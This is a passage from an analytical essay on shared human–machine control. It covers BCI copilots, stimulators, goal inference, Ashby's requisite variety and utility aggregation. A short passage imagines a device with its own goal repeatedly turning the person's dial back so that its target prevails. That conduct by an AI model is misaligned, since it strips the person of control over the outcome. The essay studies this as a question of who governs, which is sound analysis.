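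Large changes to the device's ideal reveal its influence, because the level equals that ideal anywhere from 0 to 8. Small changes around 10 don't affect the level because the person's veto already stops the device from going higher. Large changes to the person's ideal matter too. If it were 0, the level would be 0, and if it were 5 or more, the level would be 10.

The small-change result is misleading because the person can move the outcome without bringing it closer to what they want. When their ideal rises to 4.1, the level rises by more than the ideal did, and ends up 4.1 points away from it instead of 4. The person's ideal limits what the device can get, but nothing steers the level towards that ideal.

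We can estimate this roughly by varying one component's ideal evenly from 0 to 10 while keeping the other's fixed. On average, the level ends up 0.2 points from the device's ideal when the device's varies, and 2.5 points from the person's when the person's varies. If the level had stayed at 8 regardless, the average distance would have been 3.4 points in either case. The level's response to each component's ideal therefore brings it 3.2 points closer to the device's and 0.9 points closer to the person's. I would not rely on the exact figures, because they treat every possible ideal as equally likely, much as voting theorists did with combinations of votes.

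It also matters whether the other component knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions that agents can adapt to from those that come after the agents have settled on a policy. Suppose the person's ideal falls from 4 to 3.9. If the device knows this, it lowers its proposal from 8 to 7.8, and the person accepts. If it doesn't know, it still proposes 8. The person now slightly prefers the default and refuses, so the level drops from 8 to 0.

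For all these complications, interventions can settle questions that a single outcome can't. An observed level of 7 had several possible explanations, and they predict different responses:

| Why the level is 7 | Person's ideal rises to 5 | Device's ideal falls to 9 | Device's ideal falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule averages the two ideals | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Device proposes, person can refuse, default is 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
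| Device decides alone, under a ceiling of 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Raising the person's ideal by one point is enough to tell all three apart.

### An AI copilot that infers the target

Most experiments on shared control test whether the machine helps. In a prominent example from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to compensate for noise in EEG. Many everyday movements have only a few likely goals, such as the buttons on a screen or the objects on a table. Software that works out which one a person is heading for can supply much of the movement. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*.

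Four people took part, three without motor impairments and a man with a spinal cord injury who couldn't move his legs. To steer, he tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still. Software translated the resulting brain activity into movement in four directions. In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. In the robot-arm task, they had to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order.

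The two tasks used different copilots. The researchers used simulated decoder output to train the cursor copilot by trial and reward. It learned to infer the intended target from the cursor's movement and push the cursor towards it. The arm's copilot was simpler. It used a camera and object-recognition software to locate the blocks and crosses. Whenever the gripper came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block, the arm picked it up. It likewise put the block down when the gripper came near a cross.

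With the copilot, the man with paralysis hit cursor targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, according to the abstract quoted in Special Education Today. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he finished the robot-arm task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't finish it without. On an easier task with one block and one cross, reported in the paper's supplement, he succeeded in none of 32 attempts alone and in only 10 of 32 with the copilot. The other three participants went from 10 to 25 successes out of 32, from 3 to 8 out of 16, and from 12 to 30 out of 32.

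In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer who was not involved in the study, called it a preliminary proof of concept. He noted that it included only one patient and that its tasks were not meant to resemble daily life. He also said that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user".

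The evidence for that last claim goes beyond a higher hit rate, which is a gain in success and could by itself be luck in Barry's sense. The researchers told participants which target to aim for and kept changing it while the copilot stayed the same, which is half of a conflict test. A copilot that ignored the person and picked among eight targets at random would be right only one time in eight. If the cursor reliably reaches the assigned target, the person is deciding where it goes.

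The other half would be to change the copilot's goal. Researchers could ask a participant to aim for one target while biasing the copilot towards its neighbour, then measure where the cursor ends up and how long the person takes to overcome the bias. The supplement describes no trials of this kind, but it does record some accidental conflicts. In four of the paralysed participant's seven robot-arm trials, the arm also took into account which way he was steering before it picked up or placed a block. In those trials, it once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. Participants could correct some mistakes, for example by moving a block from the wrong cross to the right one.

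Some copilot mistakes, such as spilling a drink, are harder to repair than others. The risk is greatest in systems that give the machine more weight as its confidence grows, because a copilot that is confident and wrong leaves the person with the least influence when they most need to correct it. The person's goal may also be missing from the copilot's list, as when someone wants to move the gripper past a block without picking it up. Lee and colleagues say that for tasks with no fixed set of targets, such as drawing freely with a cursor, their system reverts to an ordinary interface without a copilot. That protects the person only if something detects that they have stopped aiming at targets.

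## Whose preferences explain the composite's choices

The conflict test requires changing the components' goals. Nobody can reset what a person wants for an experiment, and a manufacturer may not let anyone retune its device. An observer who can only watch has to use the explanation test, which means finding whose ranking of outcomes best predicts the composite's choices. This test treats a goal as a pattern in behaviour, and one objection is that such patterns exist only in the observer's mind.

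### Three ways to predict a stimulator

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three stances for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts the system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the system will behave as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires.

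All three methods of prediction work on an adaptive brain stimulator. A physicist could calculate the currents in the tissue. An engineer with the manual could predict that stimulation will rise when the recorded signal passes a threshold. Someone without the manual might notice that the signal keeps returning to the same value after a disturbance, and predict what the stimulator will do by assuming it is trying to keep the signal there.

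According to Dennett, a system really does have beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. Even a thermostat qualifies in a modest way. Whether the predictions come true is an objective matter, but the only way to find out is to treat the system as having beliefs and desires and check the predictions that follow.

Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's answer to the objection that the stance might be just a shortcut for people who can't do the physics. He imagines a Martian who can predict everything from physics but has no notion of belief or desire. A human overhears a phone call and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can calculate the same result, but only by following every turn of the car, and it would have no idea why so many different routes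 would have ended in the same driveway.

Dennett made this more precise in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed six pictures of the same black bars, each made of 900 dots, with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only ten dots are wrong, it is shorter to give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions, at about ten bits each. If there is so much noise that listing the exceptions saves nothing, there is no longer a pattern. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

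A goal can be a real pattern in the same sense. "The device gets as much as the person will accept" is a short rule that reproduces a long record of levels under different defaults. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by cutting an object open but which physicists can't easily do without. He contrasts centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, a point that is equally well defined but useless.

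### When opposite goals fit the same behaviour

This answers the objection that goals are imaginary, but it doesn't show that a system has only one set of goals. Two different descriptions of the same data can both be shorter than a full list of the data.

W. V. Quine had raised this worry about language. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language purely from what its speakers say and do. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", which might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". Either translation will fit the evidence if the linguist adjusts enough other entries in the dictionary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the conclusion extends to beliefs, so there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

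Dennett concedes that two ascriptions of goals could make equally good sense of everything a system did. He thinks no deeper fact would then make one right and the other wrong, but he also thinks such a tie is very unlikely.

Ties become much easier to construct once the observer allows for mistakes. The intentional stance starts by assuming perfect rationality and Dennett then revises the assumption downwards as needed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that revision. They split any explanation of behaviour into a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all its biases and errors:

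behaviour = planner(goal)

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores the goal and produces the behaviour regardless. "Behaviour" here means what the agent would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't narrow down the goal.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and find that these are always among the simplest:

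- The agent has no goal, and its planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The agent's goal is to do exactly what it does, and it succeeds perfectly.
- The agent's goal is to avoid doing what it does, and it fails every time.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation would be longer, because it would also have to specify where the agent goes wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate their preferences from this bias, an explanation has to include the strength of the bias, which was apparently greater for chocolate than for wine.

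If a sensible goal and planner together explain the behaviour, reversing both explains it equally well. Suppose a device always chooses the available level closest to 10. It may like levels near 10 and always choose the one it likes most, or it may like levels far from 10 and always choose the one it likes least. The two explanations predict the same choice from every set of options and are about the same length.

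These results depend on the programming language, because program length varies with it and someone could invent a language in which the intended explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express simple steps, such as reversing a goal, in a few symbols. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones. The problem comes from not knowing how the agent plans. If we knew it was fully rational, watching it in enough different environments would reveal its goal, apart from the choice of scale.

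People can read each other's goals, so they must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. An observer of a composite agent needs them too. Suppose a person used to ask for a level of 4 but has asked for 10 since getting an implant. Two explanations fit everything the person does. Their goal may have changed, and they are pursuing the new one sensibly, or they may still want 4, and the implant has overridden their choices.

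### Three explanations of a level of 8

This problem arises even if an observer considers only ordinary goals. Suppose the default is 0 and the level settles at 8. A single agent with an ideal point of 8 may have set it. The device may have proposed it to a person with a veto, as in the setter model. Or a fixed rule may have averaged the person's ideal point of 4 and the device's ideal point of 10, with two thirds of the weight on the device, since 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 10 = 8.

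Changing the default to 3 rules out some of these explanations:

| Explanation | Level when the default is 0 | Level when the default is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with an ideal of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Device proposes, person can refuse | 8 | 5 |
| Blend with a weight of 2/3 on the device | 8 | 8 |
| One agent whose ideal depends on the default | 8 | 5 |

If the level falls to 5, the blend explanation is wrong, and so is the explanation that a single agent has a fixed ideal of 8. If the level stays at 8, the veto explanation is wrong, but the other two remain possible.

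The last row shows how to keep the idea of a single agent even if the level falls to 5. For a default d, give the agent this ideal point:

ideal = 4 + |d − 4|

This is the formula for the highest level the person would accept, so it matches the veto explanation at every default from 0 to 10. It is also simpler in one respect, because it doesn't include the device's ideal.

The goal is odd because it makes an agent's favourite level depend on the default, which never happens when the device and the person agree on 8. But rejecting the goal for being odd requires an assumption about what agents normally want, and the record of levels can't justify that assumption.

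The conflict test would separate the two explanations. If the person's ideal fell to 3 while the default was 0, the veto explanation would predict a level of 6, while the formula would still give 8. A defender of the single agent could replace the 4 in the formula with the person's ideal, p. If the device's ideal, q, then fell to 5, the formula would need another correction. As long as q is not below p, the final version would be:

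ideal = the smaller of q and p + |d − p|

The supposed single agent now has a goal that combines both components' ideals with the person's power to refuse. Explaining the composite's choices by this goal restates the veto explanation and no longer competes with it.

### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Two groups of researchers have tried to turn Dennett's approach into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, estimated the probability that a system is an agent and not what they call a device, meaning something that merely reacts to its inputs. They simulated a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle merely reacts, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some wrong steps. Starting from even odds,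 Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | merely reacting)]

The agent hypothesis was more than 900 times as likely as the reactive hypothesis when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the reactive hypothesis was more than 200 million times as likely as the agent hypothesis. A thermostat is near the borderline between the two because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature."

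The answer depends on which goals the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for a change of goal, the agent hypothesis fitted the behaviour much better than the reactive one. When they required a single goal throughout, the reactive hypothesis fitted better. Even with changing goals allowed, the method can't distinguish one agent that changed its goal from two components that took turns steering. It also assumes that someone has already decided where the system begins and ends.

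MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a particular goal helps to predict behaviour. To compute their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, an observer imagines agents that pursue the goal with every possible degree of success, and are otherwise as random as possible. The observer then finds the imaginary agent that best predicts the real one. The score is how much better it does than random guessing:

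score = average log-probability of the real choices − average log-probability under random guessing

Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same, so the score is:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

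A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score is meant to reflect how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They note that giving negative scores to agents that do worse than chance would distinguish the two mice. But this would assume that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

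We can use the measure as a rough version of the explanation test. Suppose the device proposes, the person can refuse, and the level must be a whole number. If defaults of 0 and 3 are equally common, the level is 8 half the time and 5 the other half. Treating the composite as the agent gives these scores, out of a maximum of ln 11, or about 2.40:

| Goal used to predict the level | Score |
|---|---|
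| Person's: as close as possible to 4 | 0.02 |
| Device's: as close as possible to 10 | 0.12 |
| As close as possible to 8 | 0.40 |
| As close as possible to 4 + \|d − 4\| | 2.40 |

The device's goal predicts the composite's choices better than the person's goal does, but neither does much better than guessing. A fixed ideal of 8, which neither component has, predicts them better than either goal. Yet the person's goal and the device's goal are the only ones that affect the choices in this example. The calculation misses them because it tests for a single goal that the composite pursues directly, while each component is actually limiting what the other can get.

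The perfect score in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as MacDermott and colleagues warn, any non-random behaviour gets the maximum score for some goal about the behaviour itself. This is another version of the agent whose goal is to do exactly what it does. They therefore suggest testing goals about effects in the world. For a stimulator, this might mean testing goals about the tremor instead of the level. But an observer who tests the wrong effects may miss a goal.

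Even with the right effects, a means can look like an end. If the device's choices are connected to the tremor only through the recorded signal, a theorem in the paper implies that the device will score at least as high for controlling the signal as for controlling the tremor, even if its makers cared only about the tremor.

Goals that are easy to satisfy are also hard to detect. In a simulation, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that an agent had to reach. The agent kept behaving optimally, but its score for that goal fell because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Someone who is content with any level from 2 to 6 could get what they want every time and still have a low score.

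### Why blending actions does not blend goals

Even if a blend with a weight of two thirds on the device explains the level, it doesn't follow that the composite's goal is two thirds the device's. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) shows why with an example. In one situation, a rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece. In another, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece. Each goal has its own best path, and averaging the two paths might take the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. A rat that wanted all three pieces would take a different path and collect them all.

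The same thing can happen in the running example. If we give the person's satisfaction a weight of one third and the device's a weight of two thirds, the combined goal is to maximise:

−(1/3)|x − 4| − (2/3)|x − 10|

The blended goal is highest at 10, where it equals −2. At 8 it is about −2.67. Blending the two commands therefore produces a level that doesn't maximise the blended goal.

If dissatisfaction grew with the square of the distance, the combined goal would be highest at exactly 8. Squaring doesn't change how either component ranks the levels, so observing which level each chooses alone wouldn't show whether dissatisfaction grows this way. Observing their choices between gambles could, because squaring makes large misses count for more. Without that information, an observer can know that the composite blends two commands and still not know whether it serves any weighted combination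 of the goals behind them.

### What the internal mechanism can settle

Observers sometimes have evidence besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how this can help. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet, instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

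If we could read the procedure Alice follows, we could tell which goal she has. With one goal, the procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while with the other it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad.

The same approach would help explain a level of 8. An engineer could look inside the device for a target of 10, an estimate of what the person will accept, and a connection that lets a refusal take effect. Finding all three would strongly support the veto explanation, while finding a fixed weight of two thirds in the code would support the blend.

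This works only if the engineer knows what the parts of the mechanism stand for. A variable named "cards" may not track the cards, and a stored 10 could be a target, a safety limit or a number that nothing uses. The engineer can consult an implant's documentation, or change the number and see what happens. A brain has no documentation, and software that learned its behaviour may not have much either. MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2024 that working out a neural network's internal algorithm might reveal which variables its goals concern, even when its circumstances change, but that such research was still at an early stage.

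Internal evidence can also separate goals that usually lead to the same behaviour. Abel and Ho give the example of eating out less and cooking at home more. Knowing which goal a person has would help predict what they will do if a friend offers to cook for them.

How much the mechanism can settle depends partly on what a goal is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs must ultimately be structures in the brain. If goals are too, finding the right structure would decide between competing claims about a system's goals. For Dennett, a goal is a pattern in the system's behaviour, so the mechanism matters mainly because it helps predict what the system would do in unobserved situations.

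Even a complete wiring diagram may not show whether the device's behavior reflects its goal or a mistake. Suppose the device holds the level at 10 when 4 would be better for the person. It may be working correctly with a target of 10, or its makers may have built it to reach 4 and calibrated it badly. The circuit could be the same in both cases, so we would have to know what its makers were trying to build to tell them apart.

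## Who chooses the target and who can hold the system to it

A householder chooses a thermostat's target by turning a dial, where anyone can read it. If the dial is set to 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep the room at that temperature. The target value that a regulator works to maintain is called the set point.

If the householder turns the dial to 18, the room gets cooler, so by the conflict test the householder governs the temperature. But that control depends on the thermostat. If it breaks, the dial does nothing and the room warms or cools with the weather. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this dependence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He considered a controller who picks a target and a regulator that must obey. If the regulator can produce the chosen outcome whatever the disturbances, the controller has complete control over the outcome.

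The dial and the weather both affect such a system, but a good regulator lets only the dial affect the room's temperature. If someone tries to change the temperature another way, the regulator counteracts them as it would the weather. For example, if they open a window to cool the room, the heating works harder. Suppose the device in the running example has a set point locked at 10, and the person has a hand control that pushes the level down a little. The better the device regulates, the less the person can lower the level with the hand control.

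A regulator that can move its own set point can override the person's choice. Suppose the person turns the dial to 4 once a minute, and the device, whose ideal point is 10, turns it back after one second. The level is then 4 for one second in every sixty and averages 9.9. Both have the same right to turn the dial, but the level stays at the faster one's target almost all the time. If only the person can turn the dial, the device's speed helps keep the level where the person set it.

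Many thermostats change their own set points, for example by lowering them at night. If the householder chose the schedule, the householder still governs the temperature, through a rule instead of a single number. If the manufacturer chose it and nobody can override it, the manufacturer governs the temperature at night.

### Requisite variety

A regulator also needs the means to hold the target it has. Suppose the level drifts, so that it may be one point below the device's setting, equal to it or one point above. The device detects the drift and then picks a setting. These are the resulting levels:

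| Drift | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| +1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

To hold the level at 4, the device uses setting 5 when the drift is −1, setting 4 when there is no drift, and setting 3 when the drift is +1. Without setting 4, it can't hold any level steady. It can still produce 4 when there is drift, but when there is none the level will be 3 or 5. If it had only one setting, the drift would produce three different levels.

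Ashby proved a general limit using tables like this one. He presented them as a game in which one player picks a row, the disturbance, and the regulator sees it and picks a column, the response. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column. To get the same outcome for two disturbances, the regulator must then use two different columns. With c responses, it can produce any one outcome for at most c disturbances, so if there are r disturbances:

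number of different outcomes ≥ r / c

With three drifts and two settings, r / c is 1.5, so at least two levels must occur. This is an instance of the law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must counter.

A regulator can have enough responses but not the right ones for a given target. The three settings in the table can hold the level at 4 but not at 5, because a drift of −1 would then require a setting of 6. To let the person choose any whole-number level from 3 to 5, the device needs five settings, from 2 to 6. A regulator's limits therefore restrict which targets anyone can usefully choose.

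The law also has a form for disturbances that are not all equally likely. It uses entropy, written H, which measures average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Call the disturbance D, the response R and the outcome E, and write H(E|R) for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the response. Ashby's assumption about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). We can write the joint uncertainty about D and R in two ways:

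H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

Replacing the last term with H(E|R), which is at least as large, gives:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The second step holds because knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average. Rearranging gives the law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

If the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero and the limit becomes H(D) − H(R). For example, with eight equally likely disturbances (3 bits) and two equally common responses (1 bit), the outcome must have at least 2 bits of entropy.

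Ashby's theorem allows a system to cope with many disturbances using few actions when its surroundings absorb some of the variety. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the limit falls by log k. Ashby's own example of this passive protection is a tortoise's shell, which makes many different blows equally harmless. People often shorten the law to "only variety can destroy variety", which leaves this out. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* fairly objects to the slogan that a bacterium copes with many dangers and opportunities using only two actions, moving at random more or moving at random less.

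### What information is worth to a regulator

A device with all the right settings is no use if it can't detect the drift. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on what such information can achieve:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_open is the most that a controller can reduce the system's entropy without observing it, and ΔH_closed is the reduction it can achieve with observation. I(X;C) is the information, in bits, that the controller has about the system's state. Each bit therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment, specifies that ΔH_open must be the largest reduction across all starting distributions, because an observation changes the distribution the controller faces.

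Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without checking the switch's position, the controller can't make it any more predictable. If it checks the position first, it can turn the switch off every time and remove the full one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, it gets about 0.53 bits of information about the position and removes the same amount of uncertainty. A reset button that always turned the switch off would make checking unnecessary.

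The controller could use the same information to leave the switch on every time. The bound doesn't depend on which position anyone wants.

Good regulation also hides information from the people who benefit from it. Ashby imagined choosing between two water baths by looking at a day's temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the heat and cold it had to counter. Similarly, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell whether it is windy outside. If a stimulator keeps a patient's hand steady, the patient can't tell from the hand whether the disease is getting worse or the device is near the limit of its range. A patient who wants to choose a sensible set point may need a separate report of what the device is doing.

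### Whether a regulator needs a model

The theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is weaker than the paper's title, though the paper claims to prove the intuitive idea that a regulator must contain some model of the system it regulates.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. A regulator isn't optimal if it responds to the same state of the system in different ways that lead to different outcomes, because it could lower the entropy by favouring the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state, which they call a model.

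By this standard, the device's three-line rule for responding to drift is a model. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that copies the system's state as its output is also a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but considered those regulators unnecessarily complex.

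Conant and Ashby's definition of success matters more for deciding who governs. They first describe regulation as keeping events within a set of good outcomes, but for the theorem they define success as low entropy, and entropy measures only how predictable the outcomes are. By that definition, a device that always held the level at 10 would be as successful as one that always held it at 4.

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. In his version, the regulator receives some information, keeps part of it, and later learns which task it has to perform. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's possible states would call for different decisions in at least one task. Then a regulator that performs optimally while storing as little as possible has to store exactly the probabilities that an ideal reasoner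 would assign to those states.

A regulator may need a better model when the person it serves can change the target. Suppose a device with only settings 3 and 5 measures the drift at night and uses the result in the morning. If the target is always 4, the device only has to remember which setting to use. It can forget whether the drift was 0 or +1, because setting 3 is a best response to both. If the person may choose a new target in the morning, the device has to remember which drift it measured, because the difference could matter.

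*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to systems whose outcomes are partly random. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the regulator be simple or see everything. It starts with a "good set" of states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay in the good set forever. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, updating them as information comes in, and acting to keep its goal satisfied.

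The beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator of a door, though its supposed belief about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer chooses the good set. The observer might be a robot's designer or a biologist with a theory about an organism's evolution, and another observer could choose a different good set for the same machine. Like Dennett, they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. But their theorem takes the goal as given, so it can't be used to work out whose goal the agent serves.

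Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. The agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching several states in a certain order. Richens and colleagues recover its model of the world by offering it a choice between two incompatible goals, many times over. Which goal it pursues reveals which one it is more likely to achieve, and from enough of these choices they can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. Their estimate is wrong by at most:

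√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in any of the goals, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible rate. The maximum error is about 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of up to 11 steps, and about 0.07 if it can handle 101. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite world whose rules never change. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned a model that anyone could recover in this way.

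A device that can carry out many of a person's goals must know a lot about the world. But it could use the same knowledge to carry out a manufacturer's goals equally well if the manufacturer supplied the input.

### How a slow component can steer a fast one

In a composite of a person and a computer, the person is probably much slower. Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* surveys typing, movement, perception and memory. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), it found that in each of these, people process the information that affects a task's result at about 10 bits per second. For example, a very fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

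That figure depends on what counts as a result. Pressing a key harder doesn't change typed text, so the estimate leaves it out, but on a piano it would change the music. Cyclists on an empty road make few decisions about where to go, yet they constantly correct their balance, and counting every correction would give a higher rate. The estimate is therefore more useful as a limit on how fast people make deliberate choices than as a limit on everything the nervous system regulates.

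Musk hopes that implants could raise human output a thousandfold. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that a person's ability to make choices may not grow as fast as the speed of the connection. If so, a faster connection would mostly carry information that the person hadn't deliberately chosen.

Suppose that disturbances would cause 1,000 bits of variation per second in some outcome if nobody countered them. A person who can respond at 10 bits per second would leave at least 990 bits per second uncountered, so they can't regulate the outcome alone. But they can choose a target level from the whole numbers 0 to 10 in about a third of a second, because picking one of 11 options takes only about 3.5 bits. A device that can handle the disturbances can then hold the outcome at that level.

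Ashby called this amplifying regulation. The person doesn't get any faster, but a small choice directs a much larger capacity. One exercise in Ashby's book is to work out how much capacity each connection needs. With the numbers above, if the person keeps changing the target at 10 bits per second, the connection from the person to the device needs only 10 bits per second. The device needs at least 1,000 bits per second of information about the disturbances and at least 1,010 for its output. The AI copilot that inferred a cursor's target worked on a similar principle, since choosing one of eight targets takes only 3 bits.

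Amplification works only if the device faithfully carries out the person's choice, and it extends only to what that choice specifies. Suppose a fast component can follow any of about a trillion plans, so picking one takes 40 bits. If the person supplies 10 bits per second, about a billion plans still fit the request after one second. The device's training, its designers' defaults or chance will determine which of these it follows. In principle the person could specify a single plan in four seconds, given an efficient way to describe the plans. But if the situation changes every second, they will never catch up. A person can therefore control where a car goes without controlling how hard each wheel brakes.

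Ashby applied the law to dictators too. He argued that Hitler, who was commonly said to have total control over Germany, amounted as a regulator to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that this was still to be tested. The claim is compatible with amplification. One man can't personally counter every disturbance in a country, but his targets can prevail wherever enough people carry out his orders, though they may not govern how those people handle the details he leaves open.

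Suppose two identical stimulators face the same drift with the same sensors and range of settings. The person has set one to 4, and the manufacturer has locked the other at 10. Both hold their levels perfectly, so the entropies in Ashby's law are the same for each. The law implies that a person couldn't hold the level by hand if the drift were fast enough, and that a device with a single setting couldn't hold it either. To find out whose target each device is holding, we would have to ask the person to choose 5 and see which level moves.

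## Combining two sets of beliefs and values into one decision-maker

Each of those stimulators held a single party's target. A person and a device could instead leave the choice to one decision-maker that accounts for both their goals. It would need an aggregation rule, a function that maps the members' attitudes to one set of attitudes for the whole.

### A weighted sum of utilities

The best-known argument about which rule to use comes from economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered members who maximise expected utility. Each of them gives every outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility, with likelier outcomes counting for more. He assumed that the whole ranks gambles in this way too, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Its utility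 must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

whole's utility = w₁ × person's utility + w₂ × device's utility + a constant

The proof assumes that the whole is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, so its ranking can depend only on the utility each member expects. A coin toss between two options gives each member the average of the two options' utilities, and it must do the same for the whole. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, has this property. The weights could still be negative, but the Pareto condition, which requires the whole to prefer whatever all its members prefer, removes the need for negative weights.

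A composite agent that cares only about its worse-off member can prefer one option to another even when both members are indifferent. Suppose one option gives each member a utility of 5, while in the other a fair coin toss decides which member gets 10 and which gets 0. Each member's expected utility is 5 either way, but the composite agent prefers the first option because its worse-off member gets 5 instead of 0.

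In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to holding the whole to the same standard of rationality as its members. Suppose the whole must favour either the person or the device and considers both choices equally good. It might still prefer to toss a coin, because that gives each a chance. A maximiser of expected utility can't have this preference, because it values a toss between two equally good options the same as either option. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

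### Whether the weights measure control

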